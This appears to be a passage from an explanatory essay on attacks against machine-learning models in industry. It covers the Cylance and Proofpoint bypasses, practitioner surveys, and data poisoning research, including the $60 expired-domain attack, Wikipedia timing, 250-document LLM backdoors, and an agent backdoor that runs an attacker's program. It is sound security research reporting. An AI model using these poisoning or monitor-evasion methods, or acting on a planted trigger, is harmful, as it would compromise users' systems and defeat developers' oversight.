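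Berlin argued that cybercrime is a business, so the analysis should start with the attacker's costs. An attacker has to find a change that fools the model, then build a tool that makes many different malicious files with it without leaving a shared mark that gives them away. He has to rebuild the tool whenever the defender learns to recognize its output. Published research mainly makes the first step cheaper, and Berlin thought it was cheap already. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within a few hours if they were used on a large scale, forcing the attacker to rewrite his tool, and that machine learning would not help with the rewriting.

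Defenders also have less reason to prioritize adversarial examples when many other attacks already get past their detectors. Suppose that 1,000 malicious files get past a product in a month. Of these, 990 use an ordinary trick such as packing, which scrambles a program's contents until it runs, and ten use adversarial changes computed to fool the detector. A perfect defence against adversarial examples would stop ten files, while a modest improvement that caught one in ten of the others would stop 99.

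Biggio answered that the purpose of any defence is to make attacks harder. He said that he and his colleagues had wanted to show that some designs, such as deep learning applied directly to a file's raw bytes, were much less secure than others, and that they had never claimed to get past a complete antivirus product. Apruzzese and colleagues report two further replies from researchers. One is that a system shouldn't depend on attackers not knowing how it works, an approach engineers call security by obscurity. The other is that nobody can rule out that a powerful attacker will take an interest in these models later.

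The first of these replies doesn't much weaken Berlin's argument, since he was relying on a fast response and not only on secrecy. The weakness, as Apruzzese and colleagues point out, is that his argument is about attacks "at scale". Sophos has to stop criminals who send the same kind of file to thousands of people, and after the first few victims it can protect the rest. The attacker in an academic paper often has one target. If he writes one file for one bank, a response within hours may come too late. Berlin was also making a bet, and he gave no data on how quickly his team had stopped such an attack.

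### Cylance and Proofpoint

Advocates of the research often cite two attacks on commercial products. In July 2019 two researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security firm, announced that they could get malware past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that BlackBerry owned. The product used a model to score each file, and the researchers found that it was biased in favour of a popular video game. SC Media attributed the bias to the company's programmers having whitelisted some of the game's files, perhaps to avoid false alarms. The researchers copied pieces of text from the game's main program and added them to the end of malicious files.

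This worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. The analysis, the attack and the blog post about it took about a week. A spammer who adds "campus" to a stock tip is using the same trick, which Lowd and Meek described for spam filters in 2005.

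The researchers didn't warn the company first, because they didn't consider the bypass a software vulnerability. Loeb (2019) criticized them for this in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*. BlackBerry (2019) confirmed the problem and promised a fix within days, but denied that the bypass was "universal". The company said it affected one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances.

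Cylance described its fix to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws. The company had added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT/CC expected this to stop the text that Skylight had used and to make similar tricks harder to find. But it saw the flaw as part of a general weakness in machine learning and wrote that "we do not expect an easy solution". In a further statement, BlackBerry said that such models need retraining from time to time and that machine learning was still the most effective tool against malware.

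The case partly supports both sides. Two people beat the model in a commercial product in a week, so attacking the model is not always the harder route. But they did it by reverse-engineering the product and copying text, which broadly fits industry's claim that "real attackers guess".

The attack on Proofpoint, an email security company, was closer to the attacks in academic papers. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) summarizes how researchers at Silent Break Security noticed that Proofpoint's filter wrote its model's scores into the headers of the emails it scanned. They sent the filter many emails, trained a substitute model on the scores, and used that model to design emails that evaded the filter. The method had been in the literature for years, and the leaked scores made it practical.

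Raff, Benaroch and Farris cite Proofpoint's 2020 response for the point that the researchers had attacked only one part of the company's detection system. Raff, Benaroch and Farris judged that the other parts kept the risk low and that the company needed no particular remedy. In both cases the attackers were security researchers who published their results, so neither case shows that a criminal had used the method.

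### Managing without robust models

A robust model is hard for an attacker to fool. The usual way to build one is to train it on adversarial examples. This can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as standard training, and it usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argued that most companies shouldn't accept these drawbacks.

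Their reasoning starts from a break-even calculation. Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that a company gives up for robustness. Assume that every attack fools the normal model, that the robust model does no worse on attacks than on other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. The two models make equally many errors when

$$(1-p)(1-A) + p = 1 - A + z, \quad\text{which gives}\quad z = pA$$

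If 100 of 10,000 inputs are attacks, a normal model with 95% accuracy on ordinary inputs gets 495 of the other 9,900 wrong, plus all 100 attacks, for a total of 595 errors. To do at least as well, a robust model needs an accuracy of at least 94.05% across all 10,000 inputs. If robustness lowers accuracy by more than about one percentage point, the company is better off without it, even before paying for the extra training.

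The result depends heavily on the assumption that all errors cost the same. Raff and colleagues themselves note that a bank may get its money back after an honest mistake but not from a fraudster who has laundered it. If each successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the normal model's total in the example rises from 595 to 1,495. A robust model would then need only about 86% accuracy to break even. The calculation therefore supports their advice for a company whose attacks are rare and cost it little, but supports the opposite advice for many banks.

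They would rather change the system around the model. A company can require a credit card or a security key before it answers queries, add hand-written rules, and retrain the model regularly so that an attack goes out of date. It can also check a random sample of the model's decisions by hand, which gives an upper limit for p.

They applied this to eight cases, including Cylance and Proofpoint. One was a real crime in which fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of a person's face) to pass a tax office's facial recognition and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Eykholt and colleagues add that the fraudsters used a modified phone to bypass the camera and feed the images directly to the software, and that the system apparently let them try as often as they liked. Eykholt and colleagues call this a brute-force attack but count it as real adversarial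 evasion. The case shows that fooling a model has caused real harm, but not that the remedy is a more robust model. Raff and colleagues would have required fingerprints or registration in person.

Kevin Eykholt, who had led one of the attacks on stop-sign detectors, reached a similar position from the research side. By 2024, he and his colleagues thought that their field judged attacks too leniently and defences too strictly. Reviewers expect a defence to withstand an attacker who knows all about it and can query the model without limit, but they accept attacks that depend on assumptions very generous to the attacker. The group's example was a 2023 paper about a hospital employee who hides improper access to patients' records from a detection model. Even the weaker version of this attacker knew about 24,700 of a week's accesses to the records, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would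 observe about 140 in a week.

They then tested a defence that monitors queries instead of changing the model. An attacker trying to create an adversarial image sends many nearly identical images in a row, so a program can compare each new image with the last 50 and raise an alarm when two are too similar. On a small image classifier that they had already trained to be robust, this caught a gradient attack in 93 of 100 trials and a black-box attack in 87. An attacker can evade the program by sending harmless images between the suspicious ones. With 35 harmless images each time, the gradient attack still succeeded in only 25 trials, but with more it almost always succeeded. This requires extra queries, and the attacker has to guess how many past images the program checks.

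Monitoring queries works only if the attacker has to send them to the defender. Skylight's researchers didn't have to, because an antivirus product runs on the customer's own computer, where anyone can study it for as long as they like. Raff and colleagues accept this and write that robust methods were "one of the only viable options" for Cylance. They advise governments, banks and companies that supply models to others to consider such methods too.

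Raff and colleagues also raise the best objection to their own position: as companies improve their ordinary security, the other ways in become harder, and attacking the model will eventually be the easiest one left. Berlin's reasoning implies the same, since an attacker who always takes the easiest route will switch when a different route becomes easiest. A company that waits until then may not have a robust model ready, so Raff and colleagues want every company to include robustness in its long-term plan.

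Raff and colleagues presented a revised version at a conference on AI and ethics in 2025, but it is poor evidence of whether that change had begun by then. Its sentence about "the lack of observed adversarial attacks in the wild" is carried over from 2023, as are its eight cases, none of which is more recent than 2021.

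## What companies told researchers about securing their models

Berlin's economic argument at Sophos and the break-even calculation by Raff and colleagues both rest on the assumption that a company has considered attacks on its models and decided to spend its money elsewhere. In six studies published between 2020 and 2023, researchers asked the people who build and protect such models whether they had considered these attacks. Many had not, and others gave reasons, some of them good, for leaving their models undefended.

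### Microsoft's interviews

The earliest of these studies was *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, by Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft (2020). The team interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at 28 organizations. At some of them, one person held both roles. Eighteen of the organizations had more than 1,000 employees. Ten were cybersecurity companies, and most of the others worked in fields where security matters, such as healthcare, banking and government.

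All 28 organizations said the security of their AI systems was important to the business. Only five claimed a working knowledge of attacks on models, and only six, all of them large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about tools, 22 said they didn't have the right ones. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 out of 28, apparently by adding three government bodies that avoided the question.) One security analyst said his organization worried mainly about malware and spearphishing (emails written to trick a particular person), and that an attack on a model "looks futuristic" by comparison.

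The researchers also asked which single attack would hurt the organization most. Poisoning got ten answers, model theft six, and adversarial examples, which had received most of the academic attention, only two. Nobody chose adversarial examples in the physical world, such as altered road signs. Kumar and colleagues suggest this was because none of the organizations made cars or drones. They attribute the fear of poisoning to the fame of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post abuse. One financial company worried that someone might do the same to the system that recommended products to its customers.

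Many of these organizations worked in security or handled sensitive data, so they were probably better prepared than the average company, which makes the five out of 28 more striking. But the researchers wrote the paper to win support for new security tools and research, and 28 organizations, mostly in the United States or Europe, are too few to give a reliable percentage for industry as a whole.

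### People who had not heard of the attacks

In *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) surveyed 83 practitioners online. According to Appel's (2025) summary in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, almost two thirds rated security as important or very important. Yet 24%, or about 20 people, had heard of none of the four attacks listed: evasion, poisoning, impersonation, and inversion, which reconstructs training data from a model's answers.

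Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers to find out why people who worked with these models every day knew so little about attacking them. The interviews lasted 80 minutes on average. They recruited participants through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and paid each person $89. The job advertisement didn't mention security, so it didn't especially attract people who already cared about the subject. However, Upwork's freelancers are younger and more often male than the profession as a whole, and 21 interviews can show that a problem exists but are too few to measure how common it is.

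Nearly half of the 21 participants didn't know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place. Most learned what a project, employer or degree required, which hardly ever included attacks on models. Their security training at work dealt with passwords and phishing. Those who had heard of the attacks had often done so by chance, from a podcast or Reddit post, and found the research papers hard to follow or apply. One engineer considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields". The exception was a data scientist in military intelligence, who met such attacks regularly but had to persuade the companies that supplied the data, whose engineers would reply that they had once read a paper about it.

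A company that knows little about attacks on its models may still have made the right decision about protecting them, since a model that forecasts sales for internal use may need no special protection. Ignorance is more harmful when it leads someone to misjudge a system that outsiders can use. One of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed worked for a company whose customers queried its models over the internet. He believed that adversarial examples were possible only if an attacker got deep into the company's servers, but a black-box attacker needs only the access those customers had. Another interviewee, whose bank let clients query models built on sensitive financial data, trusted the security team to stop an attack, although ordinary security measures don't prevent a client from extracting information through permitted queries.

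In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found similar confusion among better-educated people. They interviewed 15 practitioners at small European companies, most of whom had doctorates. Each drew the path that data took through a project, marked where an attacker might strike, and then discussed attacks that the researchers described. Several started describing an attack on the model but switched mid-sentence to describing an ordinary break-in. One said that an attacker would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure to poison the data, although poisoned data could arrive through user uploads.

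*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), the largest of the early surveys, collected anonymous answers from 139 people. The 40 who said they knew about adversarial machine learning were more worried about attacks than the other 99, and their organizations had taken more precautions, such as writing an incident response plan. But they had not encountered significantly more attacks. Grosse and colleagues point out that knowing more may have caused the worry or resulted from it.

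### People who thought an attack unlikely

In the same survey, about half of the 139 respondents (49.6%) rated the likelihood of an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months as low or very low, and 17.2% rated it as high or very high. The short version of the paper is titled *Why do so?*, the answer quoted at the 2022 seminar in Germany.

Before naming any attack, Grosse and colleagues asked respondents for the most pressing security challenge in their daily work with AI. They sorted the answers by topic and counted 21 mentions of attacks on machine learning, 35 of ordinary security problems such as access control, and 52 of data security and data sharing, often in vague terms. Seven people mentioned poisoning, three evasion and one model theft. One respondent said that traditional cyberattacks also worked against AI systems and still seemed to be the most common.

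Their experience supports that ranking. Twenty-four people, or 17.3%, reported that someone had got around one of their AI systems, but when they described what had happened, few of the cases turned out to involve the model:

| What the respondent described | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other attack unrelated to machine learning, such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency | 4 |
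| Too little detail to tell | 9 |

Even among the five cases at the top, three are uncertain. Two of the three evasions were recognition errors by self-driving vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. One of the poisonings was described too vaguely to assess. In the other two cases, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances, and workers sabotaged the training data they were paid to label because they feared that automation would replace them. Neither group needed any mathematics. A security specialist interviewed by Bieringer and colleagues had similarly seen "common criminals doing semi-automated fraud using gaps in the AI", who had probably never heard of the research field.

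The 17.3% is a poor estimate of how often such attacks happen. Grosse and colleagues found respondents through their own contacts and through online groups, including one for users of a toolbox for testing models against attack, which may have attracted people interested in the subject. Nine people who looked at the questionnaire declined to fill it in because they knew too little about the topic, hadn't come across it or considered it irrelevant, which are attitudes the survey was meant to measure. Up to 35 of the 139 respondents may have been academics without industry experience, who would have had fewer chances to see a real attack. To check whether people were paying attention, the researchers included an invented threat, training data that deletes the model. Respondents rated it well below the real attacks, but some still called it highly relevant.

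Many respondents who dismissed an attack did so for reasons specific to their own work. A company that ran its own clinical studies saw little chance that anybody would tamper with the data. Some replaced their models so often that a stolen copy would soon be worthless, and others had a model that nobody outside the company could interpret. The analyst who put phishing first worked for an organization that criminals were already targeting with it. If the respondents described their circumstances accurately, these priorities are sound.

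Seven of the 15 people in the study by Bieringer and colleagues doubted that attackers would have a motive, and these doubts are harder to assess. One, who worked in healthcare, couldn't see what anyone would gain by fooling the company's model. That may be right, but people who don't know how attackers make money can't easily judge what an attack would earn. Fraudsters have an obvious reason to fool a model that approves payments, but few people would have guessed that data labellers had a reason to sabotage a model.

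Others relied on having seen no attacks. One of the 15 had a website where users could upload images, and concluded that poisoning was "not really a concern" because there had been few attempts to get around the rules. That inference is reasonable only for a company that looks for attacks, and none of the 21 people interviewed by Mink and colleagues monitored their models for them. Some tracked accuracy or waited for customers to complain, which might reveal that poisoning had made a model much worse, but would probably miss a few inputs designed to evade the model.

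### Could outsiders reach the model?

Respondents to the 2022 survey who called evasion or poisoning irrelevant most often gave the reason that outsiders could not access the data. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, checked how often this was likely to be true. They asked 271 practitioners, recruited between April and July 2023, what someone outside the company could see, change or submit, and compared the answers with what published attacks require.

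Of the 271 respondents, 25.1% gave outsiders no access to the training data, the model, its inputs or its outputs. Another 25.1% skipped at least one of the questions about access, so the share was about a third among those who answered them all. For the companies that gave no access, "nobody can reach it" was a sound reason, at least as far as the respondents knew. But 34.6% of all respondents allowed the access an outsider needs for black-box evasion, and only 4.1% allowed the access needed for white-box evasion.

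Black-box attackers usually have to send many queries. The table compares the number of queries the companies allowed with the number the attacks needed in 11 papers on evasion and 40 on model theft.

| Queries | Companies that allow this many | Evasion papers that need this many | Theft papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
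| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are too generous in what they assume an attacker can do. Most of the evasion papers need between 100 and 1,000 queries, and hardly any companies set their limit in that range. But reading the table row by row exaggerates the mismatch, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works against a company that allows a million. Adding up the higher rows (7.4 + 1.1 + 15.6) shows that such an attack could reach 24.1% of companies. An attack that needs only a handful of queries could be used against up to 44.4%. The academic attacks so far fit fewer real systems than their inventors tend to assume, but still a substantial minority.

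A company can easily add or remove a limit on queries. The survey found no sign that such choices depended on security. People who knew about AI security gave outsiders about as much access as people who didn't. Grosse and colleagues suspect that access depends on things they didn't measure, such as the product and the business model. If so, many companies were safe from these attacks because of choices they had made for reasons other than security.

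For poisoning, the claim that outsiders had no access was often wrong. Of the 71.6% of respondents who said that no outsider could access their training data, only 47.1% said they used no data from public sources. One in ten got more than three quarters of their data from such sources. An attacker who can't access the company's files may still be able to alter a public source before the company copies it. Also, 48.1% of all respondents adjusted a model that someone else had trained, using their own data, so any poisoning of the original model could carry over. These figures don't show whether an attacker could poison enough data to matter. Most published attacks assumed that the attacker controlled at least 10% of the training set.

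These figures have a margin of error of about six percentage points if the sample is representative. It may not be, because the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and groups interested in machine learning security. Most respondents' companies had their headquarters in Europe or North America. The answers also cover only the access routes respondents knew about, so real exposure may be greater.

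### Somebody else's job

Some people accepted that their models might need protection but thought someone else would provide it. Four of the 15 practitioners in the study by Bieringer and colleagues passed the responsibility to clients or other teams. The freelancers interviewed by Mink and colleagues assigned it to the security staff, the IT department, the web developers or the company's owner. One said that "nobody cares about this" in the companies where he had worked.

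The model builders were relying on the security team. But many of the security analysts Kumar and colleagues interviewed assumed that popular software libraries for building models, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, were already secure against such attacks because large companies like Google and Facebook had released them. One organization that rented its machine learning from a cloud provider also expected the provider to supply robust algorithms.

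Relying on a supplier can be reasonable. Ten of the 28 organizations in the Microsoft study used machine learning as a cloud service, and a customer who can't see or retrain a model can do little to make it robust. The mistake was to assume, without asking, that the supplier had made the model robust. Kumar and colleagues found that TensorFlow was the only library with security guidance in one place. That guidance covered traditional software attacks and linked to separate tools for testing a model against adversarial attacks.

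Companies' division of work made the gap harder to notice. A poisoner tampers with data when it is collected, but the damage appears only once the model is in use, and different teams often handle the two stages. Several data scientists told Mink and colleagues that they didn't know how their data had been gathered or whether anyone had checked it, yet they treated it as safe because it came from inside the company or from a client. A data scientist at a bank had never worked on a project with the security team and said that the two lived in different worlds. Only one of the 21 interviewees knew of a team explicitly responsible for attacks on models.

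### No defence ready to install

Many data scientists interviewed by Mink and colleagues said that if they knew about the attacks, took them seriously and had permission to act, they would look for a ready-made solution, perhaps a Python package or a setting in Google Cloud. However, none of them knew of one.

They were partly mistaken, because three years earlier Kumar and colleagues had listed CleverHans, SecML and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox as free tools for testing models against some of these attacks. A company could have used them to find out how easily its model could be fooled. Instead, people improvised. One data scientist offered colleagues a treat if they could break his model. This is a good way to find odd inputs that cause errors, but it is unlikely to uncover an attack computed from gradients.

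But they were right that no package would solve the problem. Mink and colleagues explain that many published defences failed as soon as an attacker took them into account. Defences with a mathematical guarantee often made the model less accurate, more complex or larger. Nine of the 15 practitioners in Bieringer and colleagues' study believed they already had some protection, and some of it may have been real. Several had people checking the data or retrained their models regularly. Both measures make an attack harder, although the practitioners had usually introduced them to improve the model's performance.

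Cost was the other obstacle. The data scientist in military intelligence estimated that a proper defence would take three or four very expensive specialists and millions of dollars a year. Others had no time during their projects even to read about the subject. An analyst who made financial predictions rejected any defence that made them less accurate, because the bank would lose money, and thought the security staff should adapt instead. An engineer, however, expected customers to accept less accurate predictions if an attack might otherwise ruin the whole project.

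Both answers could be right, since the break-even point depends on how often attacks occur and what each one costs. But hardly any of the people interviewed had the means to estimate those two numbers. Only one of the 21 participants in the study by Mink and colleagues had tested a model for these weaknesses before releasing it. A company that refused to pay for a defence without estimating the risk was guessing, even if it guessed correctly.

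### Models that outsiders are meant to use

These answers are mostly about models that companies built to forecast sales, sort images or detect fraud. Mink and colleagues recruited people with experience of predictive models, and the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues excluded anyone who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. Their percentages therefore can't serve as a baseline for opinion about chatbots and agents. If a later survey found more concern, the cause might be a change of mind, but it might equally be a different product, a different set of respondents or a broader question. A security manager asked about "AI risks" may be thinking of problems that aren't attacks on a model, such as staff pasting confidential documents into a chatbot or criminals using one to write phishing emails.

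Such comparisons are difficult even among the early studies. In 2022, Grosse and colleagues could not confirm Microsoft's finding that practitioners saw the attacks as "futuristic", and noted that two or three years had passed since its interviews. But Microsoft had interviewed developers and security staff at mostly large organizations, while the later survey reached individuals through online groups, and many of them worked for small companies. The samples alone could explain the different answers.

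Some of the reasons also apply less well to newer products. The company with its own clinical studies could keep strangers away from its model and data, but a chatbot on a public website has to take messages from strangers, and an assistant that reads incoming email takes in text from anyone who knows the address.

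## Poisoned training data

The companies that Microsoft interviewed in 2020 feared poisoning more than any other attack on their models. The main reason to doubt the threat was that modern models learn from hundreds of millions of pictures or billions of words, and it seemed that no outsider could control enough of that data to affect a model.

### One digit in a hundred

The 2012 attack on support vector machines shows where this doubt came from. Biggio and colleagues took an ordinary handwritten 7, labelled it a 1, and added it to the training set. They then searched for the version of that digit that would do the most damage:

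$$\max_{x_c} \sum_{k} \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_k\, f_{x_c}(x_k)\big)$$

Here x_c is the added digit, and f is the model's score after training on a set that includes x_c. The x_k are 500 digits the attacker keeps for testing, with labels y_k of +1 or −1. A test digit adds nothing to the sum if the model gets it right by a safe margin, and the sum grows as the model's mistakes get worse.

The attack is difficult to compute because every change to the added digit also changes the trained model. Biggio and colleagues used the mathematics of support vector machines to predict how the model would change. They could then compute a gradient for the digit's pixels, adjust the pixels slightly, update the model and repeat. The lower stroke of the 7 gradually straightened to resemble a 1. The finished digit did much more damage than a digit with only its label changed.

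The attacker had to know the training data and the learning algorithm, and had to add a mislabeled digit to the training set. Biggio and colleagues thought that attackers could often add data, because malware detectors often learn from samples collected on the web, where attackers can leave their own. But poisoning the same share, 1%, of a set of 400 million pictures would require four million poisoned pictures.

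### Tay

In the best-known public example, which involved no mathematics, Microsoft shut down its Twitter chatbot Tay in 2016 after 16 hours because it was posting offensive tweets. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) attributes the tweets to Tay's conversations with trolls and lists the case under data poisoning. The technology writers Lorica and Loukides also call it poisoning, on the grounds that users put racist content into the data Tay learned from and so gained control of what it posted.

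Whether they are right depends on how Tay learned. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), a follow-up to the 2012 paper, extends the definition of poisoning to systems that operators retrain on data collected during use. If Tay stored what users told it and used this in later conversations with other people, it fits that definition. But a user who simply got Tay to repeat an offensive sentence manipulated its input, not its training data.

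Tay counts as poisoning to the extent that it was learning from its users, and it shows that some people will poison a model for fun. It is weak evidence about whether an attacker could poison a model trained on a fixed dataset, because Tay's users could talk to it directly, while an attacker targeting an image model must get pictures into a dataset that somebody else compiles.

### What sixty dollars could buy

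In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an attacker could alter training data. Hundreds of earlier papers had assumed that the attacker could do this and examined the damage that could result.

Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the makers of many large image datasets publish a list of web addresses, each with a caption, instead of the images themselves. Anyone who wants the dataset downloads the pictures from those addresses, but the pictures can change after the list is published. When the owner of a website stops paying for its domain name, anybody can buy the name and put different pictures at the old addresses.

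Carlini and colleagues checked which domains had expired and what they cost. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (roughly 41,000 of about 408 million) or COYO-700M (roughly 75,000 of about 747 million).

The attack affects only people who download the pictures after the attacker buys the expired domains, so the researchers checked whether anyone still downloaded them. They bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and recorded the requests, without serving any pictures. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

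They also tested whether such a small share was enough. On their own computers, they replaced 1,000 of the images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025%, and trained a model on the result. In 60% of attempts, the model gave a particular picture the label they had chosen. In a similar test, a filter for sexual content wrongly flagged a chosen picture more than 90% of the time. Causing one specific mistake requires changing far less of the data than making a model worse at everything, which the 2012 attack had tried to do.

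Text datasets can be poisoned in a different way, through Wikipedia, which many of them include. Wikipedia publishes a copy of all its English articles twice a month. Volunteers soon remove most vandalism, but any vandalism still in an article when Wikipedia copies it stays in that copy permanently. Wikipedia copies articles on a public schedule and in a predictable order, so an attacker can time edits to be copied before volunteers remove them. From records of past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, though they conceded that blocked accounts and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker below that.

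The researchers warned the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six of the datasets now come with a cryptographic hash for each image, which no longer matches if anyone alters the file. The researchers also added an option to the most popular download program that checks the hashes and discards any image that doesn't match. Wikimedia acknowledged the problem with its copies, and the researchers advised it to copy articles in random order or to wait for corrections before releasing a copy.

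Checking hashes means discarding many images, because websites often resize or recompress pictures for innocent reasons. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. The check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

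### 250 documents

Sceptics could still argue that large language models would be hard to poison, because researchers usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so the attacker would need more poisoned text for a larger model. At 0.1%, a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) would require 260 million poisoned tokens.

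In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the success of an attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They trained 72 models in total, including repeated runs and variations in the amount of clean text.

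The researchers wanted to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a certain trigger appears in the input. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with the trigger phrase, and ended in random tokens. A successfully poisoned model wrote normally until the phrase appeared in its input, and then produced gibberish.

With 100 documents the attack failed, but with 250 it worked at every size. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. For the smallest and largest models, that was

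$$\frac{420{,}000}{20 \times 600{,}000{,}000} = 0.0035\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{420{,}000}{20 \times 13{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

of the training text. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this didn't protect it. A possible reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which makes up for the dilution.

### Harmless gibberish

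An obvious objection is that gibberish is harmless. In its summary of the study, Anthropic called the planted behaviours "low-stakes" and said it was unclear whether the result would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It added that attackers' main difficulty had always been getting their pages into the training data, and that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

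Souly and colleagues planted a more harmful behavior in a smaller experiment. They further trained a finished chatbot model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples that taught it to obey harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. But developers usually choose the data for this later training themselves, so an outsider would find it much harder to reach than the open web.

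Later training might also remove a backdoor that the model learned from the web. Souly and colleagues didn't test this on their gibberish models. They did train another model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. Two studies from 2026 examined the question more closely, with differing results.

### Web comments

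Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, first estimated how often text posted in the comment section of a website would end up in training data. They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. They put their own text in place of real comments in saved copies of the pages and ran the copies through the software that prepares data for an open model. The program that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those then got through the filters for language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

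$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%$$

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data, which is feasible for someone with automated commenting software. However, the simulation left out the defences that websites use against spam. The planted comments averaged only 37.5 words, much shorter than the documents in the 2025 study, so 250 of them might not be enough. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. This rewriting removed the gibberish attack, but about two thirds of planted false claims survived.

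Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the attacker's company in 71.5% of comparisons, up from 52.5% for a clean model. After ordinary chatbot training, the rate was 54.0% for the poisoned model and 51.3% for the clean one. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after this training, and the largest kept less than 15%. This supports the sceptics, at least for a mild bias in small models.

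### Backdoors in agents

In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues reported in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a far more dangerous behaviour had survived later training on clean data. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent download a program from the attacker's server and run it. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the subject, employed some of the researchers and funded others through a fellowship.

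In the most successful version, the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic". A computer at the targeted company could already have such paths, so the attacker wouldn't need to plant anything there. The poisoned documents looked like manuals or programmers' notes and stated in plain prose that such a path called for the command. The largest model ran the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test requests, and the later training had hardly changed that rate. The rate was 10.5% when the trigger was an unusual string of characters.

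Counting any success in 32 tries makes the attack look more reliable than it is. If p is the chance of success on a single try and is the same for every request, then

$$1 - (1-p)^{32} = 0.927, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p \approx 0.08$$

Some requests are probably more vulnerable than others, which would make the average higher than 8%. Even 8% would be alarming in an agent that encounters the trigger every day.

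The results may differ because each group planted something different. A preference for Citroën affects ordinary answers, which chatbot training changes. A rule about an unusual file path rarely comes up in later training, so it isn't corrected. The effect of model size differed too. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor worked better in larger models, with success rates of 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% at the three sizes. But they trained all three on the same amount of text, whereas developers normally train larger models on more.

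The sceptics' best remaining argument is about the amount of poison. In a training set of 100 billion tokens, 0.1% is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as in the 250 documents of the 2025 study. Hu and colleagues assumed that the attacker could get all of it into the training data. At roughly 50 tokens per comment, two million of his comments would have to survive, and at the rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, he would have to try about 1.5 billion pages. Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts, down to 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens. That is close to the total in the 2025 study, but in their abstract they claim only that the attack's success rate at that level stayed above zero.

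### Looking for a victim

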